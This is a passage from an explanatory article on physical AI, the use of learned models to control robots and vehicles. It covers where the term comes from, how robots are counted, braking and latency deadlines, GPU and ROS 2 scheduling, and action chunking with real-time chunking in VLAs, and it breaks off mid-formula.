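# Physical AI: running learned models on machines that move among people

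## What physical AI is and how it differs from AI on a screen

Physical AI is the use of learned models to move machines. The models use data from cameras and other sensors to choose what a robot, vehicle or drone does next. A learned model is a program whose behavior comes from training on examples or from trial and error, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Digital AI covers learned models whose outputs are information: text, images, code or actions inside software. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. The same model can be used in both physical and digital AI. A model that describes a photograph of a kitchen is digital AI, but it becomes part of a physical AI system when its output steers a robot arm toward the sink.

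*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the gap with the example of picking up a glass. A system may explain correctly how to do it and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, hold it steadily or notice that it has begun to slip. According to the monograph, digital models trained on text and video do learn a good deal about the physical world. It is still an open question whether that knowledge is reliable enough to act on when the objects and the surroundings change.

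### The loop of sensing and acting

The example throughout is an imaginary robot that weighs 25 kg, moves on wheels, has one arm, and carries cups through a shared kitchen at 1 m/s, a relaxed walking pace. Its battery holds 216 watt-hours. Its motors, sensors and electronics draw 30 watts, not counting the computer that runs its models. These numbers are illustrative.

The robot works in a cycle: its sensors measure the kitchen, a model picks an action, the motors carry the action out, and the sensors measure again. In symbols, let s be the state of the kitchen (where the robot, the cups and the people are), o the observation and a the action, with t counting the steps:

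oₜ = h(sₜ)
aₜ = π(oₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here h stands for the sensors, which capture only part of the state, π for the model that picks the action, and f for the physics of the room. The term w covers everything the robot does not control, such as a person who opens the dishwasher. Putting the three lines together gives the next observation:

oₜ₊₁ = h(f(sₜ, π(oₜ), wₜ))

The model's output, π(oₜ), affects its next input. When the arm reaches for a cup, it may block the camera's view of that cup. When the gripper nudges the cup, the cup's movement gives a hint of how full it is. A clumsy turn can leave the robot facing the counter at an angle that its training data hardly covered, which makes the next decision more likely to be wrong too, and errors can build up. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next.

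Some digital systems also work in loops. A chatbot's answer shapes the user's next question, and a software agent that edits a file will later read the edited version. But the file usually stays the same while the agent's model computes, whereas a kitchen keeps changing while a robot's model computes. A programmer can also restore the file from a backup, but according to *Physical AI*, physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive way to reset.

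The loop also makes failures hard to diagnose. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the gripper closes without the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the command may have arrived late. The empty gripper looks the same in each case. Even if every motion succeeds, the robot needs a way to check that the cup is clean.

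### Which parts are learned

The policy is the part of a robot's system that turns observations into actions. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make a VLA by taking a model already trained on many images and texts and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The VLA takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup by the sink", and outputs robot actions. The earlier training teaches it things that the robot recordings are too few to teach, such as what different cups look like and what "by the sink" means. The Shanghai monograph discusses RT-2, a VLA from 2023 whose developers found in experiments that this kind of pretraining helps a robot cope with situations outside its demonstrations. In many VLAs, a smaller network called the action expert generates the actions as the last step, often by refining random noise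 over several rounds.

An action at this level is a set of numbers, such as target angles for the joints of the arm. An actuator, usually an electric motor, turns commands into force and motion. Between the policy and the motor sits a low-level controller, a short and fast program that repeats one calculation hundreds or thousands of times a second. A common form is

motor command = K₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − K₂ × measured speed

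The first term pushes the joint toward its target, and the second damps the motion so the joint does not overshoot. Engineers choose the constants K₁ and K₂. The formula is far older than VLAs, and nothing in it is learned.

In *What is physical AI*, the chip designer Arm describes the same division of labor, in which AI models determine what the machine should do and control systems carry it out in real time. In the kitchen robot, the learned part recognizes cups and people and chooses the grasp and the path. Engineers designed the joint and wheel controllers, the battery management and the emergency-stop circuit. In a typical driver-assistance system, learned networks find lanes, cars and pedestrians in the camera images, while conventional code keeps the distance to the car ahead and the brake controller stops the wheels from locking. Arm says a self-driving car from the company Tensor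 has more than 400 processor cores, including a separate type for real-time, safety-critical control.

Learned models are taking over some of the work of hand-written code. NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* describes vision-language-action models (VLAs) for cars that connect perception, planning and action, including planning work that hand-written code used to do. In many walking robots, a learned policy already sets the joint targets directly, many times a second.

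A machine that runs a learned model does not necessarily keep learning as it works. Gao and colleagues separate training from execution, during which new observations change the robot's next action but not the model's parameters. A robot that drops a cup in the morning will be no better at handling that cup in the afternoon unless its builders retrain the model or give it some memory of past attempts.

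### Where the name comes from

The academic proposal for physical AI dates from 2020 and used the term in a rather different sense. *Skills for physical artificial intelligence* (Miriyev and Kovac, 2020), a short piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, called for a new kind of training for robot researchers. Empa, the Swiss materials laboratory where both worked, gives their definition on its page *Physical AI (PAI)* as the theory and practice of creating physical systems that can do what people normally associate with intelligent organisms. Computer science was one of five disciplines in the proposal, alongside materials science, mechanical engineering, biology and chemistry. Brogan's *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*, an Imperial College London article, credits the two researchers with defining the term first and reports Kovac's complaint that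 robot "bodies" had fallen far behind robot "brains". Kovac imagined robots that researchers would grow in the lab from unconventional materials.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gave the term its present meaning. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taipei in June 2024 that "the next wave of AI is physical AI" (Caulfield, *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*). The company's definition at the time, printed in Quartz, described models that understand instructions and carry out complex tasks in the real world by themselves. It dropped the earlier references to chemistry and biology and covered only the "brain". Fierce Network's *Here's why physical AI is a big deal* credits Huang's January 2025 keynote with popularizing the term, after which Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Accenture and others adopted it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown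 University, compared Google searches for several rival terms and found that "physical AI" had gained the most. By October 2026 it was an investment theme on the Chinese stock market. Wang (2026), in *物理AI火了，有那么神吗？* ("Physical AI is hot, but is it that miraculous?"), reported that shares in one company linked to it had nearly doubled within days.

Older terms share much of the meaning of physical AI, and the closest is embodied AI. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) treats the two as near-synonyms, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses the older term for systems that act in the physical world, in contrast to "virtual AI". The Shanghai monograph distinguishes them. It describes embodied AI as the study of how an agent's body shapes what it senses and does, and the agent may exist only in a simulator. Physical AI requires a real process, but that process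 needs no single body. The monograph therefore counts as physical AI a traffic system that adjusts its signals to the flow of cars and a learned controller that shaped the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Both fall outside the narrower sense of physical AI, in which the learned model chooses the movements of a machine.

Most of the methods in physical AI come from robot learning, the research field in which robots acquire skills through imitation or trial and error. "Cyber-physical systems" is an engineering term for systems that combine computation with physical processes, with particular attention to timing. Some of these systems, such as an elevator that follows fixed rules, contain no learned model.

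### A real category or robotics renamed

IQT, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, argues that the older words "robotics" and "autonomy" are incomplete. It defines physical AI by physical reasoning that generalizes. In *Physical AI*, a CSET primer for policymakers, VerWey (2026) reports that analysts and companies expect a breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT's release. Perlo and colleagues, who call these new systems embodied AI, argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for them.

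Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on robots for more than four decades, takes the other side. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he described physical and embodied AI as "kind of the evolution of what we used to call robotics". In *A boring definition of Physical AI*, the venture investor Foundamental calls Nvidia's use of the term marketing. It points out that robots have had cameras and control loops for decades, and asks what separates physical AI, as Nvidia describes it, from a 2015 self-driving prototype. It also notes that Nvidia sells one chip for training, one for simulation and one for the robot. The roboticist David Garzon Ramos said in Robohub's *Robotics and automation?* (2026) that he writes "physical AI" in his grant proposals but still tells his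 friends that he is a roboticist.

Most of these sources have a stake in physical AI. Nvidia and Arm sell the hardware or its designs, and Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, called physical AI a major bet for Nvidia. IQT and Foundamental invest in technology companies. These interests do not make their accounts right or wrong, but they explain why the term spread faster than any agreed definition of it.

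The two camps are also partly answering different questions. One is whether physical AI differs from digital AI. Hebert thinks it does, saying that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting the next word. The other is whether physical AI differs from the robotics of ten years ago, which depends mainly on how well it generalizes. IQT has an answer to Foundamental's question if one policy can handle cups, kitchens and robot bodies that were not in its training data, but not if each new kitchen requires months of engineering. The Shanghai monograph favors the term but still describes a continuum, in which a simple feedback regulator and an adaptive robot may share the same control principles and differ in the range of conditions they can handle.

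### How many machines there are

How much physical AI exists also depends on how it is defined. The best counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, and their latest full year is 2025. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* covers factories, and its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) covers almost everything else the federation calls a robot.

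| Machines | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 2025 | IFR |
| Industrial robots newly installed | more than 600,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Industrial robots newly installed, forecast | 655,000 | 2026 | IFR |
| Consumer service robots sold | almost 34.2 million | 2025 | IFR |
| Professional service robots sold | almost 250,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| of which for transport and logistics | 117,500 | 2025 | IFR |
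| Surgical robots sold | 8,400 | 2025 | IFR |
| Full-size humanoids sold | about 7,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Humanoids shipped | 22,000 | first half of 2026 | Wang |

Most of these machines are probably not physical AI. The standard definition of an industrial robot, which IFR uses, requires an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with at least three axes, but it does not require learning. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, write that most deployed robots still belong to an earlier generation of machines built to repeat a single task, such as painting cars. IFR's published totals do not separate robots with learned policies from robots with fixed programs, and they leave out cars, robotaxis and drones. The totals therefore give a rough idea of how many machines might one day run learned policies, but a much weaker idea of how many do now.

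Humanoid figures are especially hard to compare because sources count the machines differently. IFR counts only those taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment, and says most current applications are specialized and often need a remote human operator. Rachman and colleagues, using a different count, cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. Wang puts industrial use at only 12.8% in the first half of 2026. IFR also bases its service-robot numbers on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry. Ellen Rumley, who compares robot statistics between countries, told Robohub that some countries count robot vacuum cleaners differently, which can make China appear to produce millions more service robots.

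### What changes when the output is motion

A chatbot and the kitchen robot may run on closely related models, but their builders face different practical limits. The right-hand column of the table lists digital systems with a problem similar to the robot's.

| | Chatbot | Kitchen robot | Digital exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | A slow answer tests the user's patience | A slow command reaches a robot that has already moved on | Automated trading |
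| Memory, power and price | Runs in a data center that many users share | Runs on what the machine can carry and its buyer can afford | Models on phones |
| Bodily harm | Indirect, through what people do with an answer | Direct, through a collision, a trapped finger or a hot drink | Software that reads scans or recommends doses |
| Undoing a mistake | Ask again, or restore a backup | A broken cup stays broken | Payments, leaked secrets |
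| Training experience | Mostly text and software tests, which are cheap to copy | Partly robot time, with people to supervise and reset | Feedback from doctors or other paid experts |

A robot's deadlines come from its motion. At 1 m/s it covers 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so a correct answer can be out of date when it arrives. Battery life and price limit the onboard computer, since a bigger one drains the battery faster and makes the machine more expensive. Using a remote computer means relying on a network that may fail. Even a light robot can hurt someone through its speed, its grip or what it is carrying.

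A robot should plan differently when its mistakes can't be undone. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a spilled chemical and a contaminated sample, and concludes that planning has to account for whether the robot could recover from a future state as well as how likely the task is to succeed. The kitchen robot may do better to carry one cup on each of two trips than a stack in one, even if it rarely drops the stack. Rare errors also add up over many movements. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

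Training experience is slow and expensive to collect because a real robot cannot practice faster than real time. If one attempt to pick up a cup takes 30 seconds, 10,000 attempts occupy one robot for 83 hours, and someone has to put the cups back. Ten robots finish in a little over eight hours, but someone has to buy and maintain them. Gao and colleagues also cite energy use, wear on equipment and failures that leave a robot stuck in a position from which it cannot continue. Simulation avoids much of this time and expense because a computer can run many virtual kitchens at once. But if the simulation gets the physics wrong, for example by assuming the wrong friction, the robot will repeatedly make the same kind of error on a real counter.

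Delays and mistakes are not always more serious in physical AI than in AI on a screen. A factory arm behind a fence can often stop and wait for a slow computer without hurting anyone, and a robot that sorts soft toys can drop one and pick it up again. A trading program may have a much tighter deadline than any kitchen robot, and a wrong dose recommendation can kill.

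## Deadlines set by motion and braking

How quickly the kitchen robot has to respond depends on its speed, its brakes and the free space ahead of it. Suppose a cupboard door swings open in its path. The robot keeps moving at speed v for a time t, because its camera, model and motors need that long to react. It then slows at a constant rate a until it stops. Before braking starts it covers a distance vt. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

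d = vt + v²/(2a)

This distance has to fit into the free space x minus a safety margin m. Solving for t gives the longest response time that still avoids the door:

t = (x − m)/v − v/(2a)

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s has 0.8 m of free space, must keep a margin of 0.1 m and can brake at 2 m/s². It must start braking within (0.8 − 0.1)/1 − 1/(2 × 2) = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

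| Speed | Braking distance | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 1.28 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.45 s |
| 1.25 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.25 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.09 s |
| 1.67 m/s | 0.70 m | none |

A faster robot leaves its computer less time to respond because it crosses the free space sooner and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. At 1.67 m/s, the robot could not stop in time even if its computer responded instantly. A builder can also use the table to choose a speed that suits a given computer. One that needs a full second to respond is still usable if the robot drives at 0.5 m/s.

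The same formula applies to a car travelling at a town speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that must stop 1 m short of an obstacle 25 m ahead. If it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, braking takes 13.8 m, which leaves 0.74 seconds to respond. At 30 km/h the car has 2.3 seconds, and at 60 km/h only 0.25. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 24.1 m for braking alone, which leaves no time to respond. These calculations assume a stationary obstacle. Because people move, safety standards use a longer protective separation distance for them.

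Contact can set a much tighter deadline than driving. When a gripper moving at 5 cm/s touches a counter, the arm and counter together act like a stiff spring. If its stiffness is 10,000 newtons per meter, the force rises by 500 newtons per second and passes a limit of 20 newtons after 40 milliseconds (ms).

### From the camera to the motor

Everything that happens between the door opening and the start of braking has to fit into the 0.45 seconds. The survey *Physical AI* by Gao and colleagues adds up the delays for a system in which the steps follow one another:

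L = t(sensing) + t(preprocessing) + t(inference) + t(queueing) + t(network) + t(actuation)

Sensing is the time the camera needs to take an image and deliver it. Preprocessing resizes and converts the image, and inference is the run of the model. Queueing covers every wait, for instance for a busy processor. Network time arises if the model runs on another computer. Actuation is the time the motors need to follow a new command. The survey states the requirement as a probability:

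Pr(L > D) < P(miss)

D is the deadline, here 0.45 seconds, and P(miss) is the chance of a late answer that the builder will tolerate. At ten decisions a second, the robot makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the builder tolerates a chance of one in 10,000, about 29 answers a day will be late, while one in a million means about two a week. Most of them would come when nothing is in the way, but late answers may be more likely in a crowded kitchen, where the computer may have more to process.

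Two further quantities describe how old the robot's information is. If the camera takes an image at t(obs), the result is ready at t(ready) and the robot starts to act on it at t(exec), then

latency = t(ready) − t(obs)
observation age = t(exec) − t(obs) = latency + (t(exec) − t(ready))

If an answer is ready after 100 ms but the robot starts acting on it 30 ms later, the latency is 100 ms and the observation age is 130 ms. When a policy outputs an action chunk, the observation age keeps rising as the robot carries it out, because every action in the chunk is based on the same image.

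Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured most of these delays on a real two-armed robot. They moved its joints in small, regular waves in front of a screen that displayed the time, and filmed both with the robot's camera. They then calculated each delay by comparing the waves in the commands, the images and the joint sensor readings. Images were time-stamped 17.7 ms after the moment they showed and took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer. Inference took 61.6 ms on a desktop graphics card, and the arm lagged its commands by 15.3 ms. These delays add up to 127 ms, excluding network and queueing time, and inference accounts for slightly less than half. They then shortened inference to 22.0 ms by having the action expert refine its output in two steps instead of ten. This made the model 2.8 times faster but the whole path only about 1.5 times faster.

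The sum starts from an image that already shows the obstacle. If the model takes a new image only after it finishes processing the last one, a door that opens just after an image is taken may not appear in the next one for up to 62 ms. The kitchen robot would then need up to 189 ms with this hardware. That is well within the 0.45 seconds it has at 1 m/s, but about twice what it has at 1.5 m/s.

Published figures often cover only part of this path. *RAVEL* (2026), which describes a way to run VLAs without pauses, measures observation age from when the policy receives an image to when the system sends the command. That definition would leave out 66 of the 127 ms on Wu's robot. *PhyAI* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts counting earlier, when the sensor begins to capture, but stops when the controller accepts the actions. Two "reaction times" are therefore comparable only if both start and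 stop at the same points.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Under a hard real-time requirement, the system fails if it misses any deadline. *ClepsydraCache* (2021), a paper on processor memory, gives the example of an airbag controller, since an airbag is useless if it inflates after the driver has hit the steering wheel. Under a firm requirement, a late result is worthless, but an occasional miss is acceptable. For example, an arm that picks bottles off a conveyor belt can let one go past and take the next. Under a soft requirement, a late result loses value gradually. If the kitchen robot takes three seconds instead of one to decide which cup to fetch next, someone waits a little longer for coffee.

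*On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots* (Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) warns that people often mistake real-time systems for "real-fast" ones. The kitchen robot, for example, could use either of two computers. The first answers in 20 ms, except for one answer in a thousand that takes 600 ms. The second always takes 200 ms. The first is almost ten times faster on average, but at ten decisions a second it misses the 0.45-second deadline 36 times an hour, while the second never misses it.

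Hardware can break, so no system can meet every deadline under all circumstances. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that a strict definition of hard real-time would therefore exclude every real system, and concludes that hard real-time response is a property of the whole system, not just its software. In practice, a hard requirement means a very small P(miss) and a safe reaction when a part fails.

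The line between the classes also depends on the machine. *Real-Time scheduling* (Lipari and Palopoli, 2015) describes a controller that sends a new command late, so the motor keeps using the previous one. One missed deadline may hardly matter, but many in a row can make the machine unstable. How many it can tolerate depends on how quickly the machine moves and how the controller corrects errors.

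### Loops inside loops

A typical robot runs several control loops at once, and each one sets targets for the faster loop below it. The rates in the table are usual orders of magnitude, and individual machines differ.

| Loop | What it does | Usual rate | Time per cycle | Type of deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Adjusts the voltage so that the motor produces the right force | 10,000–20,000 Hz | 0.05–0.1 ms | Hard |
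| Joint control | Moves each joint toward its target angle | 500–1,000 Hz | 1–2 ms | Usually hard |
| Policy | Chooses the next targets from camera images | 5–100 Hz | 10–200 ms | Firm or hard, depending on the machine |
| Task planning | Decides what to do next | 1 Hz or slower | 1 s or more | Soft |

One robot in *Physical AI* is a hand that turns two balls in its palm. A learned model plans the hand's movements ten times a second, and a position controller running at 1,000 Hz carries them out. In a four-legged robot, a learned policy sends joint targets to a conventional controller 100 times a second.

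The fast loops let a slow model control a fast machine, but they correct only some kinds of error. If someone bumps the kitchen robot's arm, the joint controller pushes it back within milliseconds. But the controller has no information about the cupboard door, because it receives joint angles and no images. If the robot can detect the door only through the policy, the policy has a hard deadline of 0.45 seconds. If a separate distance sensor can trigger the brakes, the hard deadline applies to that sensor and its circuit instead, and a late policy only delays the robot or causes a failed grasp.

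*Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), which studied four vision-language-action models partly through 43,200 episodes of closed-loop control, reports that when a model misses its deadline, the robot acts on stale observations and succeeds less often at its tasks. One remedy is to give different outputs of the same model different deadlines. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded module, the drone system *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produces a single guidance command in 51 ms and a description of the scene in 150 to 165 ms. It gives the commands priority and runs the descriptions in the background.

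### How classical systems guarantee timing

Engineers who build airbag controllers or flight computers calculate whether the machine will meet its deadlines before it runs. They describe each recurring task by its period T, its deadline and its worst-case execution time C, the longest time it can take on that processor. A scheduler decides which task runs at each moment. Under fixed-priority scheduling, the ready task with the highest priority runs first and can interrupt the others. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the ready task with the nearest deadline runs first.

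For independent tasks on one processor, with deadlines equal to their periods, the test for earliest-deadline-first is short. All deadlines hold if

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 1

Lipari and Palopoli give an example with three tasks. The first needs 1 ms of processor time in every 4 ms, the second 2 ms in every 5, and the third 2 ms in every 6. Together they need 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.98 of the processor's time, so they all finish on time. But if the first task sometimes needs 2 ms, the total rises to 1.23, and all three tasks miss deadlines in their simulated schedule. A wrong estimate for one task can thus delay unrelated tasks. Fixed priorities limit the delays to tasks of lower priority. Giving each task a time budget also protects the others, because a task that exceeds its budget has to wait while the rest run as planned. Linux has offered a scheduler that does this since version 3.14.

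The guarantee holds only if C is a true upper limit, so engineers choose hardware and software that make C easy to find. The joint controller, which does one short calculation per cycle, typically runs on a microcontroller, a small chip that runs a few fixed programs. A real-time operating system, such as QNX or FreeRTOS, limits how long urgent work can wait for the system itself. Larger processors start likely instructions early and keep recently used data in fast memory, which makes them fast on average but makes their timing harder to predict. Lipari and Palopoli write that on modern chips, a task's worst case may be orders of magnitude longer than its average. Reserving time for that worst case leaves the chip idle most of the time.

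### Why large models weaken the guarantee

VLAs are too large for a microcontroller and usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations in parallel. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) lists the main obstacles to using GPUs in real-time systems: a GPU often can't interrupt work it has started, so an urgent job has to wait; execution times vary; and programs compete for the same parts of the chip. The hardware is also largely a black box, which makes worst-case estimates even more pessimistic, according to *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026). Running one neural network at a time makes the timing more predictable, but *DARIS* (2025), which presents a GPU scheduler, notes that this reduces throughput.

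The software around the GPU also adds delays. Liu, Wagle and colleagues (2024) showed in *Autonomy Today* that CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, can delay a task with no upper limit because of how it makes parts of a program wait for one another. They traced a system failure in a test vehicle of the self-driving company WeRide to such delays. They also found timing weaknesses in Linux and in one interface of a safety-certified version of QNX. They offer only partial remedies.

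Competition for the GPU can make a drone crash. Ali and colleagues ran the software of a fast drone in a simulated forest and added up to ten other programs that used the same GPU. With the ordinary Linux scheduler, the drone hit trees or the ground more often as they added programs, because its decisions came too late. When they reserved fixed time slices on the GPU for the flight software, the crash rate stayed roughly level. But with few competing programs, the drone crashed slightly more often than under ordinary scheduling, because the flight software sometimes had to wait for its time slice. The experiment used a desktop GPU and a simulator, so its crash rates don't apply to a real drone.

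A model can slow down even when its answers barely change. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes tests of an image classifier under load. Inference on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when other work occupied 75% of the processor, while inference on the GPU stayed near 10.6 ms. The predictions barely changed in any condition, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the fivefold slowdown.

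Many chips lower their clock speed when they get too hot, so a computer can slow down after it has passed its tests. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, ran a model that describes images on its main processor. It began to slow down after 14 to 17 minutes, which a ten-minute test would have missed, and ended up about 24% slower than at the start. A Jetson module in the same study stayed below 65 °C, and so did the Pi when a separate AI chip ran the model. But *ThermE* (2026) found that a Jetson AGX Orin under sustained load also cut its clock speeds, in stages and only once it was close to its temperature limit. Worst-case run time therefore has to be estimated from tests on a hot machine.

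Robot middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's programs, also adds delay. The most popular is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which usually runs on top of Linux. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that its standard scheduler, unlike classical ones, lists the jobs that are ready, runs each of them to the end, and only then looks for new ones. If the kitchen robot's obstacle check becomes ready just after the scheduler has listed a 200 ms map update, the check has to wait for the update to finish, however high the check's priority. The list also holds each job only once, so if two images arrive in the meantime, the next round processes only one of them. Timers can also skip a turn when the system is busy.

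Builders can reduce these effects with alternative schedulers and analyses, dozens of which Casini and colleagues review. In one experiment they describe, ROS 2 message delays kept growing on ordinary Linux under heavy load but stayed within bounds on a real-time version of Linux. But ROS 2 has changed its scheduling rules between releases, so a timing analysis of one version may not hold for the next. Messages sent over an unreliable network add more variation. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) presents a model that predicted their average latency to within about 2% across 270 test scenarios, but it does not set an upper limit on latency by predicting the average.

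### What measurements show and cannot prove

In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at Nvidia timed small image classifiers on a workstation with a real-time version of Linux. They gave the program that starts the GPU's work its own processor core, while other programs kept the rest of the computer busy. One classifier had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took 98 ms longer than its fastest. The GPU can be steady in a typical run, as in the medical-device tests, and still stall on rare occasions while it waits for the main processor.

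Their solution is to let the GPU receive the data and start its own work, with no help from the main processor once the program is running. This reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest runs to less than 0.1 ms for all five classifiers. They also measured the time from a flash of light in front of a camera to its appearance on a screen:

| How the computer handles each image | Average | Slowest | Slowest minus fastest |
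|---|---|---|---|
| The main processor receives the image and starts the GPU's work | 24 ms | 35 ms | 22 ms |
| The image goes directly to the GPU, but the main processor starts the work | 16.2 ms | 18.8 ms | 4.8 ms |
| The GPU receives the image and starts the work itself | 12.8 ms | 13.4 ms | 0.7 ms |

The test had no motors and no VLA. The method requires a fixed sequence of calculations, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that programs on the same GPU can still slow each other down through shared memory.

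A large model can also cause long delays by itself. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes a VLA that writes out its reasoning and its actions as text. Over 30 runs on a data-center GPU, it took a median of 6.1 seconds, an average of 10.5 and a maximum of 48.8. In about a tenth of cases, the model produced badly formatted text and had to try again. Faster hardware would shorten each attempt but would not limit the number of attempts. A VLA whose action expert always takes the same number of steps is easier to analyze, because its computation hardly depends on the camera image.

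Even for such a model, the slowest run in a test is not a proven worst case. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is late, a builder needs about three million runs with no late answers, assuming that the runs are independent and the conditions never change. At ten runs a second, that takes about 83 hours. By the same rule, the 620 inference runs behind Wu and colleagues' average could at best rule out a rate of late answers above about 0.5%. Real runs are not independent, because heat or a busy program can delay many answers in a row.

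Proving that a machine will always meet its deadlines would require an upper limit on the delay from the GPU, its software and everything that shares its memory. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* offers a worst-case analysis for GPU programs made of many dependent steps, which it describes as a previously open problem. Casini and colleagues still list predictable interaction between ROS 2 and AI chips as future research. In *The Advantage of the GPU as a Real-Time AI Accelerator*, Bakita and Anderson consider the GPU the best candidate for real-time AI, but they call research on guaranteed response times for AI chips underdeveloped.

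Builders can avoid the need for such a proof by having a simpler program enforce the hard deadline. In the kitchen robot, a microcontroller could check the age of the image behind the current action and apply the brakes when it reaches 0.40 seconds. If the cupboard door opens just after the camera takes an image, the robot either acts on a newer image or begins to brake within 0.40 seconds, which leaves 50 ms for the motors to respond. The check is short enough for a classical timing guarantee, however long the model takes. It protects against late answers, but not against the model failing to detect the door in a fresh image.

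## How slow models drive fast machines

A robot arm's controller typically expects a new command every 20 ms, while a VLA needs roughly 50 to 400 ms per inference, largely because of its size. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports 76 ms for π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, on a fast desktop graphics card. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) reports 405 ms for another VLA, SmolVLA, on an older card. If the robot waited for a new inference before every command, a VLA that takes 120 ms would deliver about eight commands a second instead of 50.

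### Action chunks, pauses and jerks

Most VLAs therefore output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from a single inference. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in the chunk. The execution horizon s is the number the robot carries out before moving to the next chunk. Black and colleagues set H to 50 and s to 25, so at 20 ms per action the model plans one second ahead and the robot uses half a second of each plan.

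A long execution horizon keeps the robot on one plan and saves computation, but new images take longer to influence its movements. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested different prediction horizons in two simulated benchmarks with moving objects, and about one second worked best in both. With longer horizons, the robot kept following a plan based on where the object had been.

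Under synchronous execution, the robot carries out its 25 actions, then stands still while it computes the next chunk. If inference takes 120 ms, the robot moves for 500 ms and pauses for 120 ms, so it spends 19% of its time waiting. The pauses also make its motion jerky, which puts it in situations that its smooth training recordings don't contain. A robot that is balancing or catching something can't pause at all.

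Under asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This removes the pauses but can make the robot jerk. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm has to reach past a jug. The old chunk takes the arm around the left side, and the new chunk, computed from a slightly later image, takes it around the right. Either path would work, but the arm is already halfway along the left one when the new chunk arrives. Naive asynchronous execution switches at once, which requires a sudden sideways acceleration. An older remedy, temporal ensembling, averages all the actions that different chunks predict for the same moment, which in this case would send the arm into the jug.

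### Real-time chunking step by step

Real-time chunking (RTC), Black and colleagues' method, makes each new chunk of actions continue the previous one. It needs no retraining, but it works only with models that generate actions by refining random noise. In an example setup, each step lasts 20 ms, inference takes 120 ms, and the model predicts 50 actions, of which the robot executes 25 per cycle. The 120 ms is realistic, since the full delay with RTC averaged 109 ms on the researchers' stationary robot and 139 ms on their mobile robot.

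RTC begins by forecasting the delay d, counted in whole control steps:

d = ⌊inference time / step time⌋ = ⌊120 / 20⌋ = 6

Because inference times vary, the program uses the largest of the last ten delays as its forecast of the next one. A forecast that is too high only makes the program fix a few more actions than necessary, but if it is too low, the robot switches chunks at a point where the two may not match well.

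When inference starts, the old chunk still has 25 unused actions. The robot will carry out six of them while the model computes, whatever the new image shows. RTC therefore fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match those six, which gives the model the direction the arm will be moving when the new chunk takes over.

The other 19 leftover actions also overlap with the new chunk, but the robot has not committed to them. RTC pulls the new chunk toward them with a weight W that shrinks the further ahead the action lies. For action number n in the new chunk,

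W = c × (eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), where c = (H − s − n + 1)/(H − s − d + 1)

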